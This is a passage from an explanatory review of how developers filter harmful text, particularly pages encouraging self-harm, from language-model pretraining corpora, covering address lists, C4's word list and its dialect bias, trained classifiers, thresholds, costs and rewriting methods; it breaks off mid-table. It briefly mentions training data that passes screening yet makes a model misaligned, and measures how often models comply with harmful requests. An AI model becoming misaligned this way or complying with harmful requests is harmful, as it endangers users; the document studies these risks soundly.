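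These numbers come from a model that gave high scores to any description of a violent event, so the violence scores are probably too high. The numbers also can't be compared with the 2.1% for C4, because they cover different harms and nobody scored the old books for self-harm. Racism in a 19th-century newspaper archive is unsurprising, and libraries keep such newspapers as a record of what people thought.

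Archives can also be harder to check than web pages. Arnett and colleagues got poor results when they tested a toxicity detector trained on web text on a sample from the collection. The detector tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and it gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors make old texts even harder for such programs to check.

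For self-harm, chosen sources would probably be cleaner than the web. An archive that ends before 1930 has no diet forums, but it also has no modern recovery guides or research on eating disorders, so a model trained only on it would know very little about eating disorders or recovery. Adding recent journals and textbooks would fix some of that. Selected text can improve a corpus, but so far there is too little of it to replace the web. Current models need trillions of tokens, and in Held's catalogue the carefully chosen datasets, such as collections of books and mathematics problems, form a long tail of much smaller sources.

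### Searching the whole corpus

Search avoids the main weakness of sampling, since a program checks every page. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built an index of FineWeb-2 that, like the index of a book, lists the documents in which each word appears. Indexing the German part, the largest, took nearly eight hours.

The abstract gives an upper limit of two seconds for any search, but in the paper's measurements, searches that allow for misspellings averaged about 3.5 seconds on the German text and 2.1 seconds on the French. Searches for words or exact phrases took about a fifth of a second or less. Even the slowest of these searches is far faster than reading, and the difference from the stated limit hardly matters to someone investigating a corpus.

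The main limit of searching is that the user has to supply the words. Altemir Marinas and colleagues used published lists of slurs and a list of misinformation phrases written by ChatGPT. Their introduction also mentions searching by meaning, but the searches they timed all match words or similar spellings. A blog post that praises eating very little in ordinary words would appear only if someone guessed a phrase in it. People in pro-anorexia communities use coded language, so an investigator has to know the current codes.

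Searching for a phrase also finds it in every context. The paper prints nine top results for "vaccines cause autism" from one English dataset, and only two plainly endorse the claim. Others refute it or report on court cases. A search for a rude German phrase meaning roughly "shut your face" returned a novelty mug and an entry in a joke encyclopaedia.

Someone therefore still has to read the results. The team ran 53 search terms on the German text and got an average of about 7,750 hits for each ordinary word search. Reading all of those hits at a minute a page would take more than three person-years.

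Search is much more useful when the searcher knows exactly what to look for. In tests on the small Swiss German index, the program found every ten-word passage the team had copied from the corpus and 99.5% of the 300-word ones, usually in about a tenth of a second or less. If a model produces a disturbing passage, its developer can use such an index to check whether the passage appears word for word in the corpus and delete every copy before training the next model.

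## Filtering by web address and by word

People cannot read a whole corpus, so programs have to filter out pages. The programs that need the least computing power compare each page with an existing list of web addresses or words, but they cannot identify what a page recommends.

### Address lists

Many open corpora rely on UT1, a set of web address lists from Université Toulouse 1 Capitole in France. It has separate lists for subjects such as pornography, gambling and blogs. Schools use it to control which sites pupils can open, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022). Fabrice Prigent maintains UT1 and updates it two or three times a week with addresses that people and programs have found.

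An address filter works in four steps:

1. The program takes a page's address from the crawl record, without opening the text.
2. It reduces the address to the name of the site.
3. It looks up that name in the list.
4. If the name is there, it drops the page. Every other page from the same site goes the same way.

Only the remaining pages go on to text extraction, which is far slower.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) describe such a filter in detail in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They chose ten UT1 categories, which together list about 4.6 million sites. Nearly 99% of the entries are adult sites, and 42,445 are phishing or malware sites. Only 390 concern hate, and none of the ten categories covers self-harm or eating disorders.

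They also checked the words in each address. Some sexual terms led to a ban wherever they appeared in the address, while others counted only as whole words, because short terms also occur inside innocent names such as "Massachusetts". Milder words led to a ban only if two of them appeared, which protected medical and legal pages.

When the team tried the UT1 list on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. They then inspected every site with more than 4,000 matches and found fewer than 100 that were listed by mistake, including popular blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. These sites accounted for a significant part of the matches. The team removed them from the list but did not check sites with fewer matches.

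*FineWeb2* (2025) reports that FineWeb used the same approach to remove adult content. Arnett and colleagues point out that address lists may reduce pornography but do not directly target other toxic text. GPT-4o's labels fit that view, since toxic sexual pages were the only kind of toxic page less common in FineWeb than in raw Common Crawl. FineWeb's other filters also affected these shares, so the drop is not due to the address list alone.

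### Forums and new sites

An address list has the same weakness as approving or rejecting whole sites by hand. A general forum with a few threads that encourage starvation will normally stay off the list, so the threads stay in the corpus.

Someone also has to find a site before it can go on the list. A blog that opened in March and entered a snapshot in April will probably not be there yet. Developers often process snapshots years after the crawl, which leaves time to add such sites, but when a harmful community moves to a new address, that address is unlisted until someone finds it.

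Coverage is thinner outside the main Western languages. UT1 includes some Japanese sites, and *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) extended the list. It added any site where more than a very small share of pages contained unwanted expressions or the name of a dating site, and it blocked the large forum 5ch by name. The paper acknowledges that its thresholds, set by hand to catch as much as possible, also block many harmless sites.

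### C4's word list

The list that Google used for C4 has over 400 entries, and a single match removes the whole page. Google aimed to remove offensive language, which covers hateful and obscene text as well as pornography.

Shutterstock, which wrote the list for its own search box, calls its contents subjective and invites anyone to add to them. An overcautious entry does little harm in autocomplete, because someone who wants a picture for an article on sexual health can still type the full phrase, but using the same entry to filter a corpus removes the article itself.

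The list still mainly filters sexual words. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran it on sentences that named a person, in five samples from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. The five terms it matched most often were all sexual or anatomical. A different list, built to catch hate speech, mostly matched words about race and slavery, along with the phrases "married to" and "of white".

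C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Some of that gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers removed.

### Why long pages are at greater risk

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, a 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues, is the main source on what the list removed from C4. It reports that the list removed 30 million pages, which averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that remained.

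A simple model shows how strongly length can affect a page's chances. Suppose that each token has the same small probability q of being a listed word. The list then removes a page of n tokens with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 6,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the result depends heavily on length:

| Length of page | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.7% |
| 430 tokens | 6.9% |
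| 1,400 tokens | 21% |
| 10,000 tokens | 81% |

Real pages are less uniform, since a pornographic page may contain dozens of listed words and a recipe none. But length alone could account for the whole gap. If the chance of removal is proportional to length, the average removed page has a length of

(average of n²) / (average of n)

The average page had about 500 tokens before this step. For the formula to give 1,400, the standard deviation of page lengths would have to be about 670 tokens, which is plausible because a few web pages are as long as books.

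The rule is therefore especially hard on novels, court judgments and long discussions. Arnett and colleagues describe how the makers of ROOTS, the corpus used to train the BLOOM model, instead removed texts with a high ratio of words associated with pornographic spam. This avoids removing a novel over one listed word, but it also lets through a long thread with one vile reply.

### What the removed pages were about

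Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, giving more weight to words that are frequent on a page but rare elsewhere. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

If the sample is representative, about 9 million of the 30 million removed pages belonged to sexual clusters. Some of the other 21 million were also rightly removed, because some clusters consisted of hate speech, and a cluster about gaming can include abusive pages. Still, the filter is imprecise, since most of the pages it removed were outside its main target.

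The audit also measured which groups of people the removed pages mentioned. For each of 22 search patterns, such as "lesbian" or "Muslim", it calculated the pointwise mutual information between a mention and removal:

PMI = log [ P(removed | mention) / P(removed) ]

A value above zero means that the filter removes pages with the mention more often than pages in general. Sexual orientations scored highest, well ahead of racial and ethnic identities. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, they judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be non-sexual or inoffensive. Several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the pages in this small sample were therefore text that the list was meant to catch.

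### Removal rates by dialect

The best-known result of the audit concerns varieties of English.

| Variety, according to the dialect model | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

In the finished corpus, the model assigned 97.8% of pages to White-aligned English, 0.07% to African American English and 0.09% to Hispanic-aligned English.

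The model behind these numbers learned from 60 million tweets tagged with their locations. It combined the words in the tweets with US census data on race and ethnicity to learn which vocabulary goes with which group. It gives each page a probability for each of the four varieties, and Dodge and colleagues assigned the page to the most probable one. The model classifies pages by their wording, so it cannot identify who wrote them, and it learned from short tweets rather than web pages.

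In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how well the model works on C4. They repeated the count and found 447,032 pages labelled as African American English without the word-list filter and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. Then three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 of the texts. They recognised features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 of being African American English, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

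So the 42% is the rate for pages whose vocabulary resembles certain tweets, and most of those pages may not be in the dialect. Some are song lyrics, which often contain words on the list. The true rate for African American English could be higher or lower.

A bias against the dialect still seems likely. Deas and colleagues also used a tool that detects grammar instead of vocabulary. It picks up constructions such as the missing "is" in "he running", and every construction it detects was less frequent after filtering. The dialect model had preselected the pages, so the two tools are not fully independent. Page length is unlikely to explain the result, because in a sample from another web corpus, pages labelled as African American English were about a third shorter than White-aligned ones.

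The list removed many unsuitable texts from this group, but the native speakers considered 29% of the remaining texts inappropriate for a model to produce. They often disagreed about which ones. Many contained listed words with asterisks or altered spellings, which an exact match misses.

### The filters and self-harm

C4's word list includes "sex", so the filter would remove medical writing such as a guideline on eating disorders that breaks down its figures by age and sex. Because the word is absent from C4, T5's vocabulary, which Google derived from the cleaned corpus, has no single token for it.

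| Page | Address list | C4's word list |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic's advice on sexual health | Keeps it | Drops it |
| An eating-disorder guideline with figures by age and sex | Keeps it | Drops it |
| A recovery diary with one listed swear word | Keeps it, unless the blogging platform is on the list by mistake | Drops it |
| A fluent post that praises eating very little | Keeps it, with the same exception | Keeps it |
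| A forum devoted to anorexia as a way of life | Keeps it unless someone has listed the site | Drops only the threads with a listed word |

The word list probably removes some pages that encourage self-harm, particularly long threads in which somebody swears. But it removes supportive threads for the same reason, and it is unlikely to remove pages from a community that encourages self-harm in affectionate or coded language.

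### Should developers still use word lists?

Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter web corpora. They argue that people can express hatred without any listed word, and that the meaning of an offensive word depends on who uses it and where. They also expect a model to work less well for groups whose text the filter removes. One of C4's creators told Orr that the loss of text by and about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended".

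Some developers have reached the same conclusion for a more practical reason. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the UT1 address list but leaves out C4's word list, because the word list removes a whole page for a few bad lines. In one test, dropping the word list and adding six rules for cleaning individual lines raised the yield from 21.0 to 27.2 billion tokens. A small model trained on the result also scored slightly better on standard tests. Because both changes were made together, the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from dropping the list. The line rules remove cookie notices, menus and dates rather than offensive text, so the address filters are the only rules left that target harmful content.

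A word list is easier to defend if it flags pages for a closer look instead of deleting them. Abadji and colleagues use UT1 this way in their corpus, OSCAR. They label pages from listed adult sites but leave them in, so that later users can apply a better filter. With C4's word list, a slower second filter would have to check only the 30 million flagged pages, one in 13 of the total. This would save less computing than the page count suggests, because the flagged pages are long and hold 21% of the text. But the second filter could restore the guideline and the clinic's advice.

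The second filter could not catch the post that praises eating very little, because the word list never flags it. To find posts like it, the second filter would also have to process the remaining 365 million pages, and the word list would then save no work.

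## Filtering with trained classifiers and language models

A trained classifier has a better chance than a word list of catching a blog post that praises eating very little, because it scores the whole text and can learn that a certain mix of subject and tone is typical of pages that encourage starvation. But it needs thousands of labelled examples to learn this, and people can carefully label only a few hundred at a reasonable cost. Developers therefore get most of the labels from a large language model.

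### From a few hundred labels to a whole corpus

The usual design has four steps:

1. People write guidelines and label a few hundred pages by hand.
2. They turn the guidelines into a prompt, meaning written instructions for a large language model, and revise it until the model's answers mostly match their own.
3. The language model labels thousands or millions of pages.
4. A much smaller model learns to reproduce those labels and then scores every page in the corpus.

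*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) calls this student-teacher filtering. The large model is the teacher, and developers run it on only a sample of documents because running it on billions costs too much.

Developers also filter for quality in this way. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a language model to label several hundred thousand web documents, then training a small classifier on those labels. The method also works in languages with few human labels. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which covers a Hindi model, reports using a 32-billion-parameter language model to score 320,000 documents for toxicity and educational value, then training smaller Hindi classifiers on the scores.

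This design applies a small amount of human judgement to a large number of pages, but it also spreads any mistakes in that judgement. Mendu and colleagues had experts label 491 pages by hand and had three million labelled by machine, or about 6,100 machine labels for each expert-labelled page. If the guidelines omit a coded phrase from pro-anorexia forums, the language model will probably miss it too, and the small classifier will learn that pages containing it are safe.

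### HarmFormer

HarmFormer, the classifier that Mendu and colleagues built, is the best-documented example for self-harm. The team started with a million random pages from Common Crawl and used a deliberately broad prompt to have GPT-4o select anything remotely connected with the five harms, which left about 50,000 pages. They drew the 491 pages for the experts from this pool, spreading them across topics and adding some unrelated pages for variety.

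The team then wrote a more careful prompt, with worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, and GPT-4o used it to label the three million pages. Most of those were safe, so the team discarded many safe pages to give HarmFormer a more balanced diet. It trained on 253,000 pages. (The paper gives 258,000 as the total including test pages, but its own split adds up to 281,000. The larger number is probably right, since 253,000 is 90% of it, the share intended for training.)

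HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and takes in up to 1,024 tokens of a page. It converts the text into a list of numbers, h. Five separate output layers, one for each harm, then turn h into probabilities for the classes safe, topical and toxic. The standard formula for such a layer is

p(class c) = exp(w_c · h) / Σ exp(w_k · h), summed over the three classes k

where w_c is a list of weights for class c. Training adjusts the weights, and the rest of the model, to raise the probability of whichever label GPT-4o chose.

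The results for toxic pages vary a lot by type of harm. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low.

| Toxic pages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ideological | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Sexual | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
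| Any harm | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Self-inflicted harm may be easier to classify because most of the toxic cases concern extreme dieting, as in the diet post, or suicidal ideation, so there are few subjects to learn. Hate is harder, largely because of "reporting" pages, which relay hateful statements without endorsing them. GPT-4o also had trouble with these pages, and they account for most of HarmFormer's false alarms.

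The scores in the table measure agreement with GPT-4o, which also labelled the test pages. Against the experts' labels, GPT-4o had a precision of only 0.59 and a recall of 0.83 for toxic self-inflicted harm. If HarmFormer copies GPT-4o's right and wrong answers equally well, roughly 52% (0.88 × 0.59) of the pages it flags would be truly harmful, and it would find roughly 73% (0.88 × 0.83) of the harmful ones. That gives an F1 of about 0.61, well below the published 0.88. This estimate is very rough because the experts' set had only 12 such pages. HarmFormer may also do better, because a small model cannot easily learn mistakes that follow no pattern.

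Most web pages fit within the 1,024-token limit, but a cruel reply near the end of a long forum thread may fall outside it and be missed. Doubling the limit from 512 tokens raised the overall F1 from 0.83 to 0.85. A developer can also split long pages into pieces and use the highest score, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Moderation tools

Many developers have borrowed their filters from research on social media. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) tested four well-known filters, two of which are trained classifiers. One is a small classifier from the makers of the Dolma corpus, trained on Jigsaw, a public collection of toxic comments. The other is HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

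HateBERT scored an F1 of 0.39 on HarmFormer's test pages, and 0.81 after Mendu and colleagues trained it on GPT-4o's labels. HarmFormer's underlying model scored 0.83 with the same 512-token limit, so the labels evidently made far more difference than the choice of model.

The team also tried Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments. It found 51% of the toxic pages in the experts' set of 491, while GPT-4o with its tuned prompt found 79%. Perspective was built mainly to detect hate, sexual content and bias, so it would probably give a friendly post about willpower a low score.

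A separate comparison used 1,680 short texts from a public OpenAI test set, 522 of them toxic. It included Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for screening chatbot conversations. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.82 | 0.55 | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 29% |
| Llama Guard 3 with two examples per category | 0.64 | 0.78 | 20% |
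| GPT-4o with the team's prompt | 0.72 | 0.91 | 16% |
| HarmFormer | 0.64 | 0.84 | 21% |

Perspective raises few false alarms but misses nearly half of the toxic texts. HarmFormer does only a little better than Llama Guard with examples, and it does worse than its teacher, GPT-4o, on both measures. Some of that gap may arise because the texts are short and HarmFormer was trained on web pages.

A filter should make far fewer mistakes on ordinary web pages than on a moderation test set, but one that removed a fifth of ordinary pages would be unusable.

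Some newer moderation models add a class between safe and unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for texts whose safety depends on context or policy. This label could help with a novel or a recovery diary, but someone must still decide whether to keep controversial pages in the corpus.

### Taking the higher of two scores

To miss as little harmful text as possible, Maini and colleagues scored every text twice on their scale from 0 to 5 and kept the higher score. One score came from Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model given written scoring instructions. The other came from a classifier with two parts: a 137-million-parameter embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, and an output layer trained on labelled examples.

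The recall figures use labels from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, as the reference. The F1 column averages over all six scores, so rating a text too high also lowers a classifier's F1.

| Classifier | Recall, texts scored 1 or more | Recall, texts scored 3 or more | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10% | 26% | – |
| Embedding model | 77% | 68% | 0.41 |
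| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Higher of the two scores | 95% | 75% | 0.36 |

Llama Guard's 10% understates its performance, because a score of 1 covers mild swearing, which Llama Guard was not designed to catch. Its 26% for texts scored 3 or more better indicates how little of the harmful content in web text a chatbot filter may find.

Taking the higher of the two models' scores raises recall because a text is missed only if both models score it too low. The embedding model missed 23% of the texts scored 1 or more, and Qwen missed 11%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 0.23 × 0.11 = 2.5% of the texts. Both missed 4.6%, so the two models tend to miss the same texts.

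False alarms also add up, since one model's mistake is enough to raise the score. The combined F1 is lower than the embedding model's alone. The team accepted this because it wanted a clean "safe" set, and noted that other uses might need a different balance.

They also made the embedding models more cautious. Training minimises a total penalty for wrong answers, and they multiplied the penalty on every unsafe example by a factor λ, which was 100 for the larger embedding models. A weight that high favours flagging dozens of harmless texts over missing one unsafe one.

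The classifier that other developers can download is one of these larger models, used alone. It detected 66% of the texts rated 3 or higher, compared with 75% for the pair. The heavy penalty probably helps explain why Minder and colleagues' August 2026 audit found that most of the classifier's "severe" labels were false alarms.

The Llama models that Maini and colleagues tried as scorers were also overcautious, and often gave a 4 or 5 to texts that people had scored 0.

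### A word list in front of a classifier

Most web pages are unrelated to any given harm, so running a classifier on all of them wastes computing power. *Deep Ignorance*, which aimed to remove technical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, used a word list to decide which documents needed a closer look.

The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted specialised terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had marked as sensitive, then rechecked each term individually. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers were in sensitive ones, which left 6,178 terms.

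Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents, went straight into the corpus. This check takes very little compute and can run on ordinary processors. The remaining documents went to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team had trained as a classifier.

The team trained the classifier on 198,184 documents. Nearly all of the expert-labelled ones were scientific papers, so the classifier might have failed to recognise the same knowledge in a news article or an exam. To prevent this, the team used one language model to rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, and a second language model to label about 75,000 web documents that the word list had flagged.

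In a test that included web documents, the word list caught 98% of the sensitive ones, but only 44% of the documents it caught were sensitive. The classifier can rescue the harmless ones, but it never sees a document that the list lets through, so the recall of the whole filter is

r = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the recall of the word list and r₂ is the classifier's recall on what the list passes to it. If r₂ were 0.9, the biology filter would find 0.98 × 0.9 = 88% of the sensitive documents. A self-harm list that caught half of the harmful pages would limit the same classifier to 45%. It is hard to explain laboratory virology without technical terms and easy to encourage starvation without them, so the design probably suits the first task much better.

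The team estimates that filtering took 0.83% of the computation needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The main text attributes this to the classifier, but the appendix shows that the figure covers the whole pipeline. Llama 3.3 70B used about two thirds of it to prepare the labels and rewritten documents. Running the classifier on the corpus took about 0.25% of the training computation.

Filtering was less negligible when measured in machine time, presumably because it used the chips much less efficiently than training did. It took 80 graphics processors about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 used to train one model. But a developer needs to filter a corpus only once to train many models on it.

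### Choosing a threshold

A classifier like ModernBERT gives each page a score s between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the score above which pages go. Suppose that s is the true probability that the page is harmful. Let H be the damage from keeping a harmful page and G the loss from deleting a good one. Deleting the page is the better choice when

s × H > (1 − s) × G

which rearranges to

s > G / (G + H)

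The threshold is 0.5 if keeping a harmful page is as bad as losing a good one, and 0.01 if it is 99 times as bad.

The *Deep Ignorance* team mostly used 0.0105, which by this formula makes a missed document about 94 times as bad as a lost one. The team did not derive it that way, though. It settled on a value that removed about 5% of the data for the last stage of pretraining, and a classifier's scores are often poor estimates of probability anyway. For that last stage, which used 89 million documents, the options compare as follows:

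| Filter | Share of documents removed | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 9.36% | 8.3 million |
| Word list, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
| Word list, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 removes another 2.6 million documents, but the counts alone are not enough to determine how many of those were worth removing.

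A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off. In it, 0.4% of C4's 365 million pages encourage self-harm, which is GPT-4o's figure, and a classifier has the error rates below at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful pages kept | Good pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 584,000 | 182,000 |
| Medium | 85% | 0.5% | 219,000 | 1.8 million |
| Low | 97% | 5% | 44,000 | 18.2 million |

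Lowering the threshold from high to medium discards between four and five good pages for each extra harmful page caught. Lowering it from medium to low discards about 93. Real classifiers have different error rates, but catching the last few harmful pages nearly always discards the most good pages for each one caught.

Losing even 18 million pages is tolerable by volume. Reflection AI discarded about 86% of its deduplicated English web text because of its quality, so a safety filter that removes another 5% hardly changes the size of the corpus. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also found that a low threshold lets even a poor classifier filter effectively, given enough pretraining compute.

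The lost 5% is a biased sample, because a classifier makes most of its mistakes on pages that resemble harmful ones, such as recovery guides, clinical advice and news reports. By GPT-4o's count, C4 has only about 2.6 million pages that discuss self-inflicted harm without promoting it. A low threshold could remove most of them while barely affecting the total, and a model would then have little text from which to learn how people recover.

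Different harms therefore need different thresholds. A developer loses little by filtering weapons protocols strictly, since few users need them. For self-harm, a moderate threshold seems wiser, perhaps with a second check on borderline pages.

### The price of having a language model read everything

A developer could also skip the small classifier and have a large language model judge every page. The basic cost is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so those below are only illustrative. The second corpus is Marin's collection of 25.25 trillion tokens.

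| Price per million tokens | C4 | Marin |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $16,000 | $2.5 million |
| $1 | $156,000 | $25 million |
| $5 | $780,000 | $126 million |

The actual cost would be higher because the model's instructions must be sent with every page. Instructions of 800 tokens would be nearly twice as long as the average C4 page and would raise the cost from $16,000 to about $45,000, though many providers charge less for text repeated across requests. Even $45,000 is far less than the $76 million that human readers would cost at a minute a page.

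Developers who run their own models can compare the computation directly. Processing a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, while training a model with P parameters takes about 6P operations per token. Reading the training data once therefore costs a fraction

2N / 6P = N / 3P

of the training run. For Beam, P is 23.4 billion, since only that many of its parameters are active for any one token.

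| Model that reads the corpus | Cost when training a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Cost when training Beam |
|---|---|---|
| HarmFormer (149 million parameters) | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| A 7-billion-parameter language model | 34% | 10% |

Filtering takes less computation relative to training as the trained model grows. For Maini and colleagues the ratio was high because their model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Scoring a text with Qwen 2.5-7B took about 1.4 times as much computation as training their model on it once. For a large developer, an overhead of 10% is substantial but feasible, and it makes sense to run the safety check last, after deduplication and quality filters have shrunk the corpus.

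Using the large model only for doubtful cases can cut the cost. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing post-training data, first scores each text with a small toxicity classifier. In its example settings, it accepts texts that score below 0.1, rejects those above 0.5 and sends the rest to a language model. If 3% of Marin's text scored between those thresholds, the $2.5 million would drop to about $76,000, plus the cost of the small classifier. But a polite post that encourages starvation might well score below 0.1 and be accepted without being sent to the language model.

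Busa-Fekete and colleagues save money by judging groups of similar documents. Their program arranges the corpus into a tree of clusters and asks a language model about a random sample from each cluster. If nearly all of the sample is good, the program keeps the whole cluster, and if nearly all of it is bad, it discards the whole cluster. Otherwise it splits the cluster and tries again. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of good documents among those it keeps is at least

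1 − β − √(log(1.3K/δ) / n)

where β is the share of bad documents that the program tolerates in a sample, n is the sample size and K is the number of clusters in the final division.

The researchers designed this method to filter for quality, where good and bad documents are both common, and it improved their models' scores on standard tests. Harmful pages are too rare for the guarantee to help much. With 1,000 clusters and δ = 0.05, reducing the square-root term to 0.4%, which is the entire estimated share of self-harm pages in C4, would require sampling about 635,000 documents from each cluster. The method might still catch a pro-anorexia forum whose pages form their own cluster, but an isolated post among ordinary diet blogs would probably remain in the data.

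A large model would still make errors even if developers paid for it to read every page. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, but they still need guidelines that settle the hard cases. Checking for openly harmful pages is also limited, because training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, as Anthropic found in October 2026.

### What developers disclose

Most developers say very little about how they filter harmful text. Reflection AI's report on Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, is unusually detailed about web data in general, tracing 245 billion raw pages through every stage of cleaning. On safety, it says the company removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal information. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work, which suggests that Beam's corpus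 had no dedicated filter for pages that encourage self-harm.

The report also gives neither the number of pages that the safety filters removed nor the filters' error rates. It does give 98.2% precision, 96.5% recall and a 0.06% false positive rate for a program that detects blank pages in scanned documents. Publishing the same three measures for a safety filter would take some extra labelling, but would give outsiders far more information than a statement that filtering took place.

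The largest developers of closed models were no more specific in 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentioned its moderation tool and safety classifiers, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 mentioned safety filtering, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 mentioned deduplication and classification. None of these documents gave the amount of text the filters removed or how often they were wrong.

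Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes using a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then pretraining models from scratch without that information. The paper presents this as an experiment, so it is weak evidence about the training data of Anthropic's products.

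The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. In the template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, companies must describe in general terms the measures they took to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law. A developer can do this in a few sentences about blocklists and classifiers. The description can leave out pages that encourage extreme dieting, because most of them are legal.

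## Labelling, rewriting or masking harmful text instead of deleting it

Deleting a harmful page also deletes what a model could have learned from it. A model that was never trained on pro-anorexia posts may fail to recognise the style when a user writes in it. Maini and colleagues found some evidence for this when a model trained only on the safest pages later complied with more harmful requests than one trained on everything. Several teams have therefore tried keeping harmful text in the corpus in a changed form, or leaving it in and preventing the model from learning some parts of it.

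The methods are easiest to compare on a single page, so we return to the 600-word blog post that praises eating very little and assume that a classifier has flagged it.

### Tags that mark harmful text

The smallest change is to add a label. The model still trains on the whole diet post, but learns to associate it with the label. Korbak and colleagues tried an early form of this in 2023, using scores based on human preferences. According to Maini and colleagues, models of around 100 million parameters trained this way produced less toxic text than models corrected only afterwards, in fine-tuning.

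Maini and colleagues use one special token as a tag for "potentially unsafe content". A program inserts the tag at random points in every flagged passage, about once for every 20 tokens, and never in a safe one. The diet post has around 800 tokens, so it would get about 40 tags. The model learns to predict the tags along with the words, so it gives a tag a higher probability when a text resembles flagged material.

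That expectation can steer the model when it writes. In ordinary beam search, a program keeps several candidate texts at once, extends each by a token, and retains those with the highest total log-probability. The modified version, SafeBeam, adds a step. For each candidate y it computes

p(tag | y)

which is the probability that the next token would be the tag. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest values, then chooses the most probable of the rest. If a user asks for encouragement to fast, continuations that start to sound like the diet post should drop out.

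SafeBeam always discards half of the candidate continuations, so it keeps the least suspicious ones even if they are still harmful. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also switch SafeBeam off.

### Rewriting pages as warnings and refusals

Rewriting replaces a harmful page with a safer version. Maini and colleagues took web pages that scored 1 to 3 on their severity scale and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, rewrite them. They told it to keep the facts, explain why the subject is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. They used twelve prompts to produce formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has over 100 billion tokens, nearly two thirds as many as C4.

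The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues and called the set RefuseWeb. In each dialogue, one speaker makes a harmful request, and the other politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests something better. The team then had a Llama model rewrite these dialogues as short educational articles and called that set Moral Education.

The diet post could score a 3 or a 4, because the scale does not clearly place it. If it scores 3, it might be rewritten as a classroom talk on the dangers of extreme dieting. If it scores 4, it might become a conversation in which someone asks a friend for help eating less, and the friend declines and suggests seeing a doctor. In both cases the model trains on text that covers the subject without the original post's admiration for it.

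One of the paper's own examples shows that rewriting can lose facts and add errors. The original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture. Its opening omits the town and the year, and it has the victims hanging from trees, which the original does not mention and which is wrong, because the mob used a light pole. The original also recorded the event without endorsing it, so Mendu and colleagues' scheme would probably have classed it as topical and left it alone.

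### What each step contributed

To compare the steps, Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data and gave them all refusal training. They then fine-tuned each model on school maths problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. They included the maths fine-tuning because harmless training like this tends to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks | Change in points |
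|---|---|---|
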